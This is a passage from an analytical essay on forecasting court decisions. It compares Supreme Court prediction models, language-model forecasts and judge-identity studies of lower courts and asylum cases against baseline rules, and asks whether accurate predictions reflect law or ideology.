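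This model has more inputs than Ruger's, about 1,500 columns of data, but they are of the same kind. They include the justice's identity, the issue, the parties, the lower court, and the justice's past rates of reversing and dissenting. One input measures how far the lower court's ruling lies, on a left-right scale, from the justice's usual votes. The subject of a case might reflect some doctrine, since a justice may hold settled views on patents, for example. Otherwise the model's advantage comes from the justice's identity and voting history.

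Blackman also ran FantasySCOTUS, an online league he founded in 2009 in which people predict the Court's decisions. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman later analysed more than 600,000 of these predictions, from over 7,000 participants, in *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*. In *Justice Alito*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman recalls that the best players got up to 85 per cent of cases right, against about 70 per cent for his algorithm at its peak around 2016. He says he now runs the league mostly as a novelty, partly because recent appointments have left fewer votes in doubt and partly because anyone can ask an AI agent for a better forecast than his algorithm produced.

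### Fifteen years of briefs and transcripts

Stiglitz's own model belongs to this newer generation. He collected about 1,000 decisions, containing some 9,000 votes, from the 2010 to 2024 terms. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each justice's vote from a structured summary of the case. Other language models wrote the summaries from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the argument transcript. Each summary covers the legal questions, the consequences of adopting one rule over another, and the number and tone of the questions each justice asked each side.

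The model gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. To forecast the case, Stiglitz used these nine probabilities to simulate the vote 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counted how often a majority voted to reverse.

Stiglitz trained on the terms up to 2023 and kept the whole 2024 term for the test. Cases in the same term share circumstances, such as the Court's relations with the president, and a random split would let a model learn these from the test term. An earlier model by other researchers used random splits and scored 74 per cent. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the first decision of the test term, so the base model cannot have memorised the results. The summaries are a possible weak point. If the language models that prepared them had been trained on text about the 2024 decisions, the summaries could have favoured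 the side that won. He has since been posting forecasts of the 2025 term while it is under way, which would avoid this problem.

The model correctly predicted 74 per cent of votes and 82 per cent of cases in the 2024 term. Stiglitz also tested the older methods on that term, after retraining them on more recent data and slightly simplifying Ruger's. The table compares them all with the constant rule.

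| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger's method | 68% | 72% |
| Katz's random forest | 68% | 75% |
| Katz's random forest, using only what was known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |

Ruger's method, which beat the professors in 2002, was slightly worse at predicting case outcomes than a constant rule, which makes the same prediction for every case. The random forest did exactly as well as the constant rule once Stiglitz removed information that arrives after the argument, such as how long the justices take to decide. The FantasySCOTUS players were easily the best at predicting votes, though they could read commentary and wait until just before a ruling, but they beat the constant rule on case outcomes by three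 points.

### Nine cases

Only Stiglitz's full model clearly beats the constant rule of "always reverse" at predicting case outcomes, and its margin is just five cases. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases and affirmed in 15, so the constant rule makes 15 errors. The model made ten, one third fewer.

Stiglitz's precision and recall figures imply that the model predicted "reverse" in 47 cases, as the rule would have, and "affirm" in the other nine. It was right in seven of those nine and wrong in two, which put it five cases ahead of the rule. If the model were no better than the rule on those nine cases, each would be an even bet, and it would still get at least seven right about 9 per cent of the time. One term is too short to establish that the model predicts outcomes better than a person who always answers "reverse".

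There is much stronger evidence for a weaker claim, that the inputs clearly contained information about which way the Court would go. Someone who picked nine of the 56 cases at random and labelled them "affirm" would be right seven or more times only about once in 1,400 attempts. The model's probabilities also made good use of this information. Whenever the model gave its favoured result a probability of 75 per cent or more, that result followed. This model very probably satisfies the second premise, though the margin could be anywhere from slight to large.

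Stiglitz retrained the model without the oral argument transcripts to measure their contribution. This version still had the lower court's decision, the legal stakes drawn from the briefs and the name of each justice. It predicted "affirm" in seven cases and was right in three, so it got one fewer case right than always predicting "reverse" would have. Seven cases picked at random would include at least three affirmances more than a quarter of the time.

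Macro-F1 overstates this version's performance. It scored 0.55 on cases against 0.42 for "always reverse", because the constant rule scores zero on affirmances. But labelling seven cases at random would average about 0.48, so simply varying the answers can raise macro-F1 a little above the baseline's. On individual votes the version without argument did have a real lead, 70 per cent against 65, so the briefs and the justices' names helped to predict how each justice would vote, but not which side would win.

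The model's failure to beat the constant rule should not count as a failure to learn law, because a lawyer who knew existing law perfectly might not beat it either. The Court's docket consists largely of disputes that have divided the lower courts or have sound legal arguments on both sides, and Leiter's realism predicts that legal reasons will often leave such cases open. Stiglitz adds that the Court is in a meaningful sense making law when it decides them.

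### What the justices give away

Without the transcripts, the model predicts cases no better than the constant rule, so the third premise depends on what the transcripts contain. The justices tend to press the side they are inclined to reject. John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, studied 28 cases and found that the side that received more questions lost 86 per cent of the time. Stiglitz's summaries record how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom.

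Suppose a spectator at the housing tribunal has never heard of the 90-day deadline. Judge Ames asks the tenant three times why she waited until day 97, and the spectator correctly predicts that the tenant will lose. The prediction works because the judge is applying a legal rule, but the spectator has learned only to read Judge Ames and could not predict the outcome from a case file without a hearing.

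A model that uses transcripts could be in the spectator's position. Its forecast is legitimate, because the justices ask their questions before they rule and a lawyer would listen to them too. But its score reflects the justices' work on the case, much as the intake codes in the study of complaints against lawyers reflected the staff's work. If a justice asks hostile questions because precedent is against the petitioner, the model benefits from the precedent without representing it, and it would benefit just as much if the hostility were political.

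The benefit also differs by justice. Adding the transcripts raised accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but barely changed it for Justices Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Without transcripts, the model predicted only about 55 per cent of Gorsuch's votes. Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson are open about their views at argument, whereas Gorsuch has a more complicated approach to law that the other case materials do not capture.

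### Votes as policy preferences

Political scientists have an explanation for whatever else the forecasts pick up. Jeffrey Segal, who in the 1980s modelled the Court's search-and-seizure cases, and Harold Spaeth developed the attitudinal model, which holds that justices decide cases mainly according to their policy preferences. They argue that the justices are free to do this because they hold office for life, have no higher court above them and choose their own cases.

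In an invented example, police search a car, an office desk and a bedroom, listed from least to most intrusive. One justice, who gives great weight to catching criminals, would uphold all three searches. A second would uphold the car and the desk, and a third only the car. Each justice upholds searches up to a personal limit of intrusiveness. Anyone who knows the three limits can predict every vote, including votes on new searches that fall between these in intrusiveness.

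Constitutional law protects a bedroom from searches more than a car. A justice who followed precedent faithfully would draw a line somewhere between the two, and a model of that justice's votes would look the same as a model of one who drew the line for policy reasons. Segal's variables are legal factors, but the success of a model that uses them does not show whether the justices treat them as law or as matters of policy.

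Common measures of ideology have a similar weakness. Martin–Quinn scores place the justices on a line from liberal to conservative by finding the positions that best explain who votes with whom. If five justices shared a theory of interpretation that happened to favour conservative results, the scores would put them together on the right, just as if they shared a party's policies. Predicting votes from such scores therefore tests whether the voting pattern is stable, but not whether it is political.

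*DRAssist* (2025) explains that Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the voting record in earlier cases. Their method ignores what a case is about, and it got 83 per cent of votes right. It cannot forecast decisions, because it needs eight votes to predict the ninth. Its accuracy also does not show that ideology explains the votes better than law does. Justices who vote together may share politics, but they may also have read the same clear statute, and many of the Court's decisions are unanimous.

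### Who is hard to predict?

Forecasts can test some implications of the attitudinal model. Under this model, the justices with the strongest ideological commitments should be the easiest to predict, and those in the middle the hardest. Cases that divide the Court along familiar political lines should also be easy to predict.

Stiglitz's results support the claim about cases. The model predicted 86 per cent of the votes in 6–3 cases, more than in unanimous cases (75 per cent), 5–4 cases (68 per cent) or 7–2 cases (66 per cent). Many of the 6–3 decisions set the six conservatives against the three liberals. The Court also saves many of its most controversial cases for June, and the model got about 90 per cent of June's cases right, compared with about two thirds of those from March to May. If the June cases were legally the hardest of the term, one would expect lower accuracy in that month.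 The base rate may explain some of June's accuracy, however, because the model leans towards predicting reversals and would do better in a month with more of them. Eight of its ten errors in the term were affirmances it had predicted as reversals.

The model correctly predicted 86 per cent of the votes of Sotomayor and Jackson, the two most liberal justices, but only 67 per cent of Alito's and 70 per cent of Thomas's, the two most conservative. It did better on Roberts and Kavanaugh, whom commentators often describe as swing votes. Stiglitz concludes that the attitudinal model gets "partial, asymmetric support".

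These percentages also need a baseline, because some justices vote to reverse more often than others. Stiglitz's precision and recall figures for each justice determine that justice's reversal rate to within about one vote. The last column of the table shows how many points the model gains over always predicting that the justice will vote to reverse.

| Justice | Model's accuracy | "Always reverse" (approx.) | Gain in points |
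|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 70% | 16 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Jackson | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| Kagan | 71% | 64% | 7 |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Roberts | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 |

Roberts and Kavanaugh now look like the justices for whom the model added least. They seem easy to predict because they usually vote to reverse. Alito and Thomas vote to reverse much less often, and the model added about 11 points for each. The gains are largest for the justices furthest from the centre and for Gorsuch, and smallest for the three conservatives nearest the centre. This pattern is much closer to what the attitudinal model predicts than the raw accuracy figures are. But the data cover only one term, with about 56 votes per justice, so a gap of four or five points between two justices amounts to two or three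 votes.

Even so, a single left-to-right ordering of the justices cannot explain every vote. Isgur points to two recent 6–3 decisions against President Trump. In *Trump v. Illinois*, on sending the National Guard into Illinois, Kavanaugh voted against the president and Gorsuch for him. In *Learning Resources*, on tariffs, they swapped sides, and the other seven justices voted as before. An ordering has to put Gorsuch to the right of Kavanaugh to explain the Illinois vote, but the tariff vote requires the reverse. Defenders of the attitudinal model can reply that a justice may hold different preferences on policing and on trade. That is plausible, but each dimension added to the theory reduces the number of voting patterns it rules out.

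Stiglitz also offers an explanation for why the liberal justices are predictable that does not depend on how committed they are. The conservative majority has more control over which cases the Court hears, and many of the hard ones split that majority. In *NRC v. Texas*, a lower court had struck down a decision by the federal nuclear regulator. The Supreme Court reversed, in an opinion by Kavanaugh, because the statute did not entitle the challenger to judicial review. Alito and Thomas dissented and would have reached the merits. A liberal justice had little reason to hesitate in such a case, because sympathy for the regulator and respect for the statute both supported reversal.

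### Splits that never happened

Stiglitz trained his model on the justices' votes, but most people who want a forecast now ask a chatbot, whose training data includes a great deal of journalism about the Court. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models (Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four were released before the term's first argument, so their original training cannot have included the decisions.

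Stillwell and Harrington report that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than legal analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical legal grounds.

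A good score can hide this error. Suppose a model predicts that the Court will reverse by six conservative votes to three liberal ones, but the Court reverses unanimously because the challengers sued in the wrong court. The model scores 100 per cent on the outcome and 67 per cent on the votes (six of nine), even though it missed the legal point that decided the case.

Isgur's test was less careful than Stillwell and Harrington's study but had similar results. She gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case of the 2024 term. It predicted a unanimous Court in 21 per cent of cases and a 6–3 split in 42 per cent, but 42 per cent were actually unanimous and 15 per cent were 6–3. Even if the model had identified every real 6–3 case, nearly two thirds of its 6–3 predictions would have been wrong. Isgur attributes the errors to the text that language models learn from. She cites a study that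 found that media coverage of the Court used words such as "Republican" and "liberal" three times as often in 2023 as in 1980, and she argues that the models repeat that picture of the Court. Her test involved one unnamed model, and she describes it in support of a book arguing that the Court is less partisan than people think.

Stiglitz's model, which was trained on the justices' votes, also missed cases of this kind. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case from the 2024 term, it predicted a reversal, but the Court unanimously affirmed, holding that federal courts could not review the government's decision to revoke its approval of a visa petition. A forecaster who knew only the politics of immigration would expect the justices to divide, but they agreed because a statute limited the courts' powers.

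These failures are better evidence about the third premise than the successes. In a case that divides the Court on party lines, a model that tracks ideology and a model that tracks the justices' legal views will usually give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when a technical rule overrides the political stakes, and in those cases the general-purpose models tended to follow ideology. The four that Stillwell and Harrington tested are more than a year old, and newer models may be better at spotting such rules.

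### A leaning or a theory of law?

Stillwell and Harrington, like most critics of these forecasts, contrast ideological alignment with legal analysis. On this view, a model that has learned that Alito usually sides with the prosecution has learned a fact about Alito rather than about the law, because no statute or precedent makes his sympathies a reason to affirm a conviction. The model would be relying on a non-legal regularity, as the judge program does when it uses Judge Ames's name.

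But many justices say they follow a theory of law. Textualists hold that a statute means what its words say, whatever legislators hoped to achieve, and originalists hold that the meaning of the Constitution was fixed when it was adopted. By Leiter's standard, both are legitimate ways of arguing about law, because other judges accept them as such. A justice who applied either theory faithfully would show a leaning, because old texts tend to favour some litigants over others. A model that learned this leaning would have learned a by-product of a legal method, as it would from Judge Ames's strict reading of deadlines and Judge Brook's purposive reading.

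Justice Sotomayor seems to regard predictability itself as a bad sign. In April 2026 she worried that successful AI forecasts meant the justices were not opening their minds enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. But a justice who never departed from a sound legal method would be at least as predictable as a partisan, so predicting a justice's votes accurately does not show which kind of justice is casting them.

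A vote can distinguish them only when the method and the preferred result conflict. *Thompson v. United States*, from the 2024 term, may be an example. Thompson was appealing his conviction for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. The question was whether a statute that punishes "false" statements also covers statements that mislead without being false. Stiglitz's model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to affirm, probably because they usually side with prosecutors. They voted to reverse, and Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the text overrode their general scepticism about criminal defendants.

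The whole Court agreed, including justices who are not textualists and whose politics differ from Alito's and Thomas's, and the simplest explanation is that the statute uses the word "false". A defender of the attitudinal model could answer that Alito and Thomas may have liked the result, since conservatives often dislike broad federal prosecutions over business dealings, but that would not by itself explain the other justices' votes.

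In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, by contrast, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring websites with sexually explicit material to check their visitors' ages. Thomas wrote the majority opinion. He and Alito have often used the First Amendment to strike down regulation, and the model wrongly predicted that they would vote to reverse the lower court, which had upheld the law. Stiglitz suggests that the model relied too much on their usual legal position, when conservatives favoured this regulation. Thomas's supporters would say that his vote was consistent with that position, because states have always had the power to keep such material from children.

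Both explanations came after the votes, and either theory can be made to fit almost any vote after the fact. A fairer test would specify each justice's legal method in advance and check whether it predicts the votes. Lawyers tried this informally in National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026). Before the Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a warrant for the phone locations of everyone near a bank robbery, they gave three legal AI platforms the briefs and the argument transcript. They asked each platform to predict every justice's vote and justify it by that justice's approach to law. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. All three also predicted that Gorsuch, a conservative, would side with Chatrie, the convicted robber, because of Gorsuch's views on property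 rights.

Feldman reports that the Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the location records was a search, although press reports after the argument had suggested that the government would win. The platforms did well and gave legal reasons for their forecasts. But always predicting reversal would have picked the same side, and the lawyers stress that one case with one attempt per platform cannot establish reliability.

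In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They collected 489 Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. Language models read each justice's earlier opinions and scored them on fourteen questions, such as whether they favored text or purpose, fixed or evolving constitutional meaning, and deference to government or suspicion of it. The average scores formed the justice's profile. The models then received the facts of one of 110 test cases, a yes-or-no legal question and an unnamed justice's profile, and predicted how that justice would answer.

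Each test case appears twice, once with the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once with the dissenter's, and the correct answers are opposite. A model without a profile has to give the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50 per cent. With profiles, ten models averaged about 62 per cent, and the best reached 71 per cent. The profiles therefore give some information about how a justice will vote. The gain came entirely from the dissents, where accuracy rose from 9 to 41 per cent, while accuracy on majority opinions fell from 91 to 83 per cent.

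Without any profile, the models' answers matched the Court's actual ruling 91 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to recall. Always giving the more common answer would have matched it 57 per cent of the time. A profile therefore had to move a model away from a result it already associated with the case, and it succeeded for fewer than half of the dissenters. On cases the models had never encountered, profiles might help more or less than they did here.

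One of the fourteen questions asks whether law should favour limited government and traditional values or an active government and progressive change, which is close to asking about party. When Zheng and colleagues dropped it, the models still beat the 50 per cent baseline by about 10 points, compared with about 12 for the full profile. This is not good evidence that legal method predicts votes independently of politics, because some of the other thirteen questions are also political. Whether equality means identical treatment, or whether courts should defer to the government, divides American conservatives from liberals almost as sharply. Zheng and colleagues concede that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate. They also acknowledge that a model may recognise a justice from the profile alone, in which case it could still use everything it has read about that justice's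 politics, even with the name withheld.

The test is also limited to cases with a dissent, so it excludes unanimous decisions such as *Thompson*, in which shared legal reasons are most likely to have outweighed the justices' differences. Of the fourteen questions, only the one about following precedent did not improve predictions in these divided cases when the models received it alone, though a lawyer might expect a judge's respect for past decisions to matter most.

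## Lower courts and agencies: predicting from who decides

All nine justices normally hear the same case, so nobody can observe how other people would have decided it. Trial judges and agency officials usually sit alone, and many courts assign cases at random, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Over a few hundred cases, each judge should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims, reliable and unreliable witnesses, and good and bad lawyers. If one judge still grants far more claims than another, the cases cannot explain the difference. A model that predicts better when given the judge's name has therefore learned something other than the merits of individual cases, and to that extent the third premise of the argument from accuracy is false.

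### Two officials and one pile of claims

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people whose disability "seriously limits" their ability to work. A computer assigns each claim at random to one of two officials, Cole or Dean, and each decides 500. Cole grants 20 per cent of her claims and Dean 70 per cent of his, so together they grant 450 and refuse 550. Predicting refusal every time would be right for 55 per cent of claims. A program given only the official's name, and no information about the claimant, predicts that Cole will refuse every claim and Dean will grant every claim. It is right about 400 of Cole's claims and 350 of Dean's, or 75 per cent of the total.

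Because the two piles are alike, the gap also shows how many claims depend on which official decides them. The table assumes that Dean and Cole agree about which claims are stronger and differ only in how strong a claim must be to be granted. On that assumption, Dean would grant every claim that Cole grants and another 50 per cent of all claims, so half of all claims would have ended differently with the other official. If the two also disagree about which claims are stronger, the share is more than half.

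| Claims, from strongest to weakest | Cole | Dean | Correct using only the name | Correct using only the claim's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20% | grants | grants | half | all |
| Middle 50% | refuses | grants | all | half |
| Weakest 30% | refuses | refuses | half | all |
| Accuracy | | | 75% | 75% |

The last column shows a program that is given the exact strength of each claim but not who will decide it. It can do no better than chance on the middle half, so it scores 75 per cent, the same as the program given only who decides. A program given both would score 100 per cent.

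This doesn't prove that Cole or Dean is misapplying the law, because "seriously limits" is vague and each may have a consistent and defensible reading of it, as Judge Ames and Judge Brook had of the filing deadline. But the law doesn't treat the result of a lottery as a reason to pay someone a benefit. For the middle half, the legal reasons allow either result, and the prediction also depends on the decision-maker's name.

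Even when offices assign claims at random, a gap between two officials' grant rates may not show that they decide differently. If one grants two claims in ten and the other five in ten, the gap could easily be luck, so the comparison needs a long record for each official. The officials must also receive claims from the same pool. An office in a mining town and one in a university town will receive different claims, even if each assigns its own at random.

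### American trial judges and the cases they cite

US federal trial courts, called district courts, say they assign cases at random. The Minnesota court uses a virtual deck of cards with a judge's name on each card. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil lawsuits that 2,394 federal district judges had decided since 1880.

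They first checked whether cases had been assigned to judges by lottery. For each decade and each circuit (a region with several district courts), they calculated the share of cases in each category, such as civil rights or contracts. They then tested whether each judge's share could have arisen by chance. If 40 per cent of a circuit's cases concerned civil rights, a judge with 45 such cases out of 100 would pass the test, but a judge with 70 would fail. After they corrected for the number of tests, fewer than 1 per cent of the 18,355 comparisons failed.

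This is weaker support for random assignment than it looks. The average comparison involved only about six cases of the relevant type, and because there were so many tests, only a gross imbalance counted as a failure. Courts also assign cases randomly within a district, whereas Mahari and Lera compared each judge with the whole circuit. The Second Circuit includes both Manhattan and Vermont, which almost certainly receive different mixes of lawsuits. A sensitive test should have found many such differences even if every district assigned its cases randomly.

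Plaintiffs won about 25 per cent of the lawsuits. In a test with a 10 per cent false alarm rate, 38 per cent of judges had plaintiff win rates significantly different from that figure. One judge ruled for plaintiffs in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. Mahari and Lera accept that some of this spread arises because win rates vary between circuits and have mostly fallen over time.

Next they trained programs to predict who won without any facts about the dispute except its type, date and circuit. Some programs also received the judge's gender, experience, workload, past win rate and the party of the appointing president. The test sets contained equal numbers of wins and losses, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 56 to 65 per cent, depending on the type of case. The judge's past win rate, workload and experience often mattered more than party.

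Other programs used the judge's citations instead of the biography. American judges cite precedents to justify their rulings, and they have some choice about which to cite. Mahari and Lera counted how often each judge cited 2,403 prominent cases in the first tenth of the judge's career, compressed the counts into 30 numbers, and left those early cases out of the test. These programs did about as well as the biographical ones, with more than 65 per cent accuracy where they were most confident. Mahari and Lera conclude that judges form their idiosyncrasies early, and that for 6 to 8 per cent of judges the citation record is predictive across all their rulings.

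But a judge's citations also reflect the law. In civil rights cases, the two most informative citations were to *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex v. Catrett*, Supreme Court decisions of 1986 that legal scholars say made it easier for defendants to end a lawsuit before trial. Judges who cited them unusually often ruled for plaintiffs less often. That may reflect the judges' leanings, but it may also reflect the date, since no judge whose early career ended before 1986 could have cited either decision during it, and plaintiffs have done worse in recent decades. Judges must also follow their own circuit's precedents, and Mahari and Lera acknowledge that the judge's court probably confounds the citations. Every program also received the date and the circuit, so not all of the accuracy above 50 per cent is due to the judge.

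The figure of 6 to 8 per cent has a more serious problem. For each of 224 judges, Mahari and Lera assembled test cases of which plaintiffs had won exactly half. The program did significantly better than chance on 22 judges, about twice the 11 expected by chance, though a correction for repeated testing reduced the number somewhat. A judge's early citations are the same in all of that judge's later cases, so used alone they would produce the same prediction every time and score exactly 50 per cent. The higher scores must have depended on something that varied between cases, which leaves the type of lawsuit, the date and occasionally the circuit, perhaps in combination with the citations. A judge who grew stricter over the years would fit this result as well as a judge with a fixed bias. The spread of win rates is better evidence that the judge matters.

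### Thirteen French judges and a general model

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, built a separate model for each judge, using 18,937 French appeal court rulings from 2007 to 2017 on where children should live after their parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors for courts to consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but does not rank or weight them, so individual judges should matter about as much here as anywhere. French law punishes the profiling of named judges with up to five years in prison, and Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words.

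For each of the thirteen judges with more than 300 rulings, a "specialist" model was trained only on that judge's rulings. A general model was trained on 11,975 rulings by the other judges. A language model extracted the inputs from the judgments, including what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, and the parents' housing, work and behaviour. The mother won in 67 per cent of rulings, so always predicting "mother" would give 67 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 27 out of 100.

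Zambrano's main comparison is between a specialist model for one judge, given the pseudonym Orillon, which had a macro-F1 of 92.85, and a general model, which had 82.63. The specialist's score is based on 63 test rulings, of which it got 60 right. In a second run, with a slightly different balance of training cases, the same algorithm got 57 right and its macro-F1 fell to 86.54. The general model's 82.63 comes from a different algorithm and from 2,376 rulings by other judges. On Orillon's rulings in the second run, the general model scored 88.59, higher than the specialist.

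A fair comparison uses the same judge's cases for both models. Zambrano made 39 such comparisons, one for each pairing of judge and algorithm, and the specialist model did better in 31 of them.

| Algorithm | Judges whose own model beat the general one (of 13) | Average gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 | about 5 points |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 9 | about 3 points |
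| Support vector classifier | 9 | about 6 points |

The gain is real in these data, and impressive given that the general model had 15 to 39 times as many examples. But it is much smaller than the headline ten points, and the judge's personality is only one possible source of it. Zambrano reports no check that cases reached the judges at random. Most of the 13 judges each sat in one city for years, so a model trained on one judge's cases is also trained on one city's rents, commuting distances and lawyers. Many of the cases also involved several children, each with a separate ruling. If some siblings were in the training set and others in the test set, the specialist model would have been trained on rulings about the same family, and the general model would not.

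Some specialist models, each trained on one judge, also did surprisingly well on other judges' rulings. A random forest trained on a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.14 on the rulings of a judge on Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean, while the Réunion judge's own model scored 84.68. Zambrano nevertheless writes that the specialists' patterns do not transfer to other judges. The test had only 72 rulings, so the difference may be due to chance, as may many of the differences that favour the specialists.

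The strongest pattern in the data, which the judges shared, was the link between rulings and the parents' requests and the child's wishes. Both are legal factors, and French civil courts may not award what nobody has requested. When Zambrano removed them from the general random forest, its macro-F1 fell from 79 to 61, a difference of 18 points compared with three to six for the judge. Removing abuse, neglect and the other facts about behaviour made almost no difference. Zambrano reads this as a gap between custody law's priorities and what courts do, but it could equally be because few rulings involve such facts. The judgments reported abuse by the father in only 6.9 per cent of rulings, so a model could handle all of those badly and lose little, much as a model could miss Bench-Capon's age condition and still score well.

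### Surnames in Strasbourg

In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling used even less information, predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation from only the surnames of the judges who sat on each case, 185 names in all. They trained a separate model for each of nine articles of the Convention, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 75 per cent for models that used parts of the judgments' text. Zambrano calls this striking evidence that the judge matters.

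Testing on equal numbers of violations and non-violations is right for finding out whether the judges' names carry information, but the Court's actual docket is not balanced. Chen (2018) pointed out in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, a comment on an early version of the study, that the Court finds a violation in about 80 per cent of such cases. Always predicting "violation" would therefore forecast real cases better than using the names.

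The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does not assign judges at random either. The judge elected from the defendant state sits on the case, and the Court allots each country to one of its sections. The Polish judge's surname on a case therefore often indicates that Poland is the defendant, and because judges serve limited terms, it also indicates the rough date. If a state keeps failing to investigate deaths in custody, its judge's name will appear on repeated findings of a violation, however that judge votes.

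In an example from Medvedeva and her colleagues, chambers that included the Polish judge Lech Garlicki found no violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, in 38 of 44 cases. On Article 14, which forbids discrimination, they split almost evenly, with 34 violations and 36 non-violations. The researchers stress that these figures describe the chambers, not Garlicki's votes, so a judge's name may reveal little about the judge. The surname test shows that the makeup of a chamber is correlated with which side wins, but it cannot separate the judges' leanings from the conduct of the states before them.

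### Asylum and the luck of the draw

The best-known evidence that outcomes depend on who decides comes from asylum cases. In the United States, many claims go to immigration judges employed by the Department of Justice. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, popularised its title as a name for the problem. In its most quoted comparison, between judges in the same Miami building, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another.

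Ten years later the gaps were just as wide. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects government records, reported in *Asylum Decisions Depend on Judge Assigned* (2017) that the chance of being granted asylum in San Francisco and in Newark ran from 3 to 90 per cent depending on the judge. An earlier TRAC report, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, put the gap between judges for the typical applicant at more than 56 percentage points.

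Two judges in Phoenix came close to the example of Cole and Dean. They decided 281 asylum cases between them from 2012 to 2017, according to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*. One refused 8.8 per cent of applicants and the other 66 per cent. If they heard equal numbers of cases, the judge's name alone would predict 79 per cent of the decisions, against 63 per cent for always predicting a grant. TRAC cautions that some variation is natural because the merits of cases differ. If one of the two mostly heard applicants held in detention, for example, their cases would not have been comparable.

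*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) used predictive models to look for extraneous influences on immigration judges and found two main ones, the individual judge and the political climate. The political climate is hard to classify as extraneous because the attorney general, a political appointee, can issue rulings that bind immigration judges. A new administration may therefore change asylum law as well as the political mood.

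A more recent Canadian study, *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025), analysed 59,112 published refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. Grant rates for individual judges ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, yet the judge's identity hardly helped a random forest to predict outcomes. Decision-makers rejected 72.9 per cent of the claims, so the table compares each version with a program that always predicts rejection.

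| What the model could use | Accuracy | Gain over always "rejected" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's identity only | 73.2% | 0.3 points |
| Claimant's gender, origin and age, locations, documents | 73.9% | 1.0 |
| Legal ground, credibility and other explanations in the decision | 74.1% | 1.2 |
| Everything | 79.1% | 6.2 |

Barale and colleagues also report F1 scores much higher than their accuracy, with 89.8 for the full model. With two possible outcomes, macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy on the same cases, so the F1 and accuracy figures must come from different data. The accuracy on the test set is the safer guide.

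The judge may matter a great deal even though knowing the judge's identity improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose three officials decide equal numbers of similar claims and grant 5, 25 and 45 per cent of them. A program given their names will predict refusal every time, because each official refuses more often than not. It will be right 75 per cent of the time, the same as a program without the names, although a claimant's chance of success is nine times as high with the third official as with the first. Accuracy measures only how often the predicted outcome is right, so when most officials refuse most claims, it can miss large differences in claimants' chances.

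The Canadian disparities are not clear evidence of luck, because the cases do not seem to have reached the judges at random. Barale and colleagues compared three judges who had rejected every claim with three whose grant rates were above average. Children and gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender claimants went disproportionately to the first group, and they did better when the second group heard them, by 20 and 54 percentage points. But any group of claimants would do better with the second three judges, because the researchers chose the first three for having granted nothing. The figures are therefore weak support for Zambrano's conclusion that the result depends more on the luck of which judge is assigned than on the claim. Barale and colleagues warn that such gaps may come from differences in the cases, from specialisation or from lawful discretion, and that they cannot tell which with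 any of their methods.

In their full model, the hearing date was the most influential input, and legal explanations ranked well below the date and the judge. They conclude that the model relies mostly on context and procedure. The ranking somewhat exaggerates that reliance, because their importance measure favours inputs with many values. The trees can split the cases by date in many more ways than by legal ground, since there are thousands of possible dates and only a handful of grounds. The date can also reflect something legally relevant, such as a recent coup in the claimant's country.

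### Knowing the result on the first day

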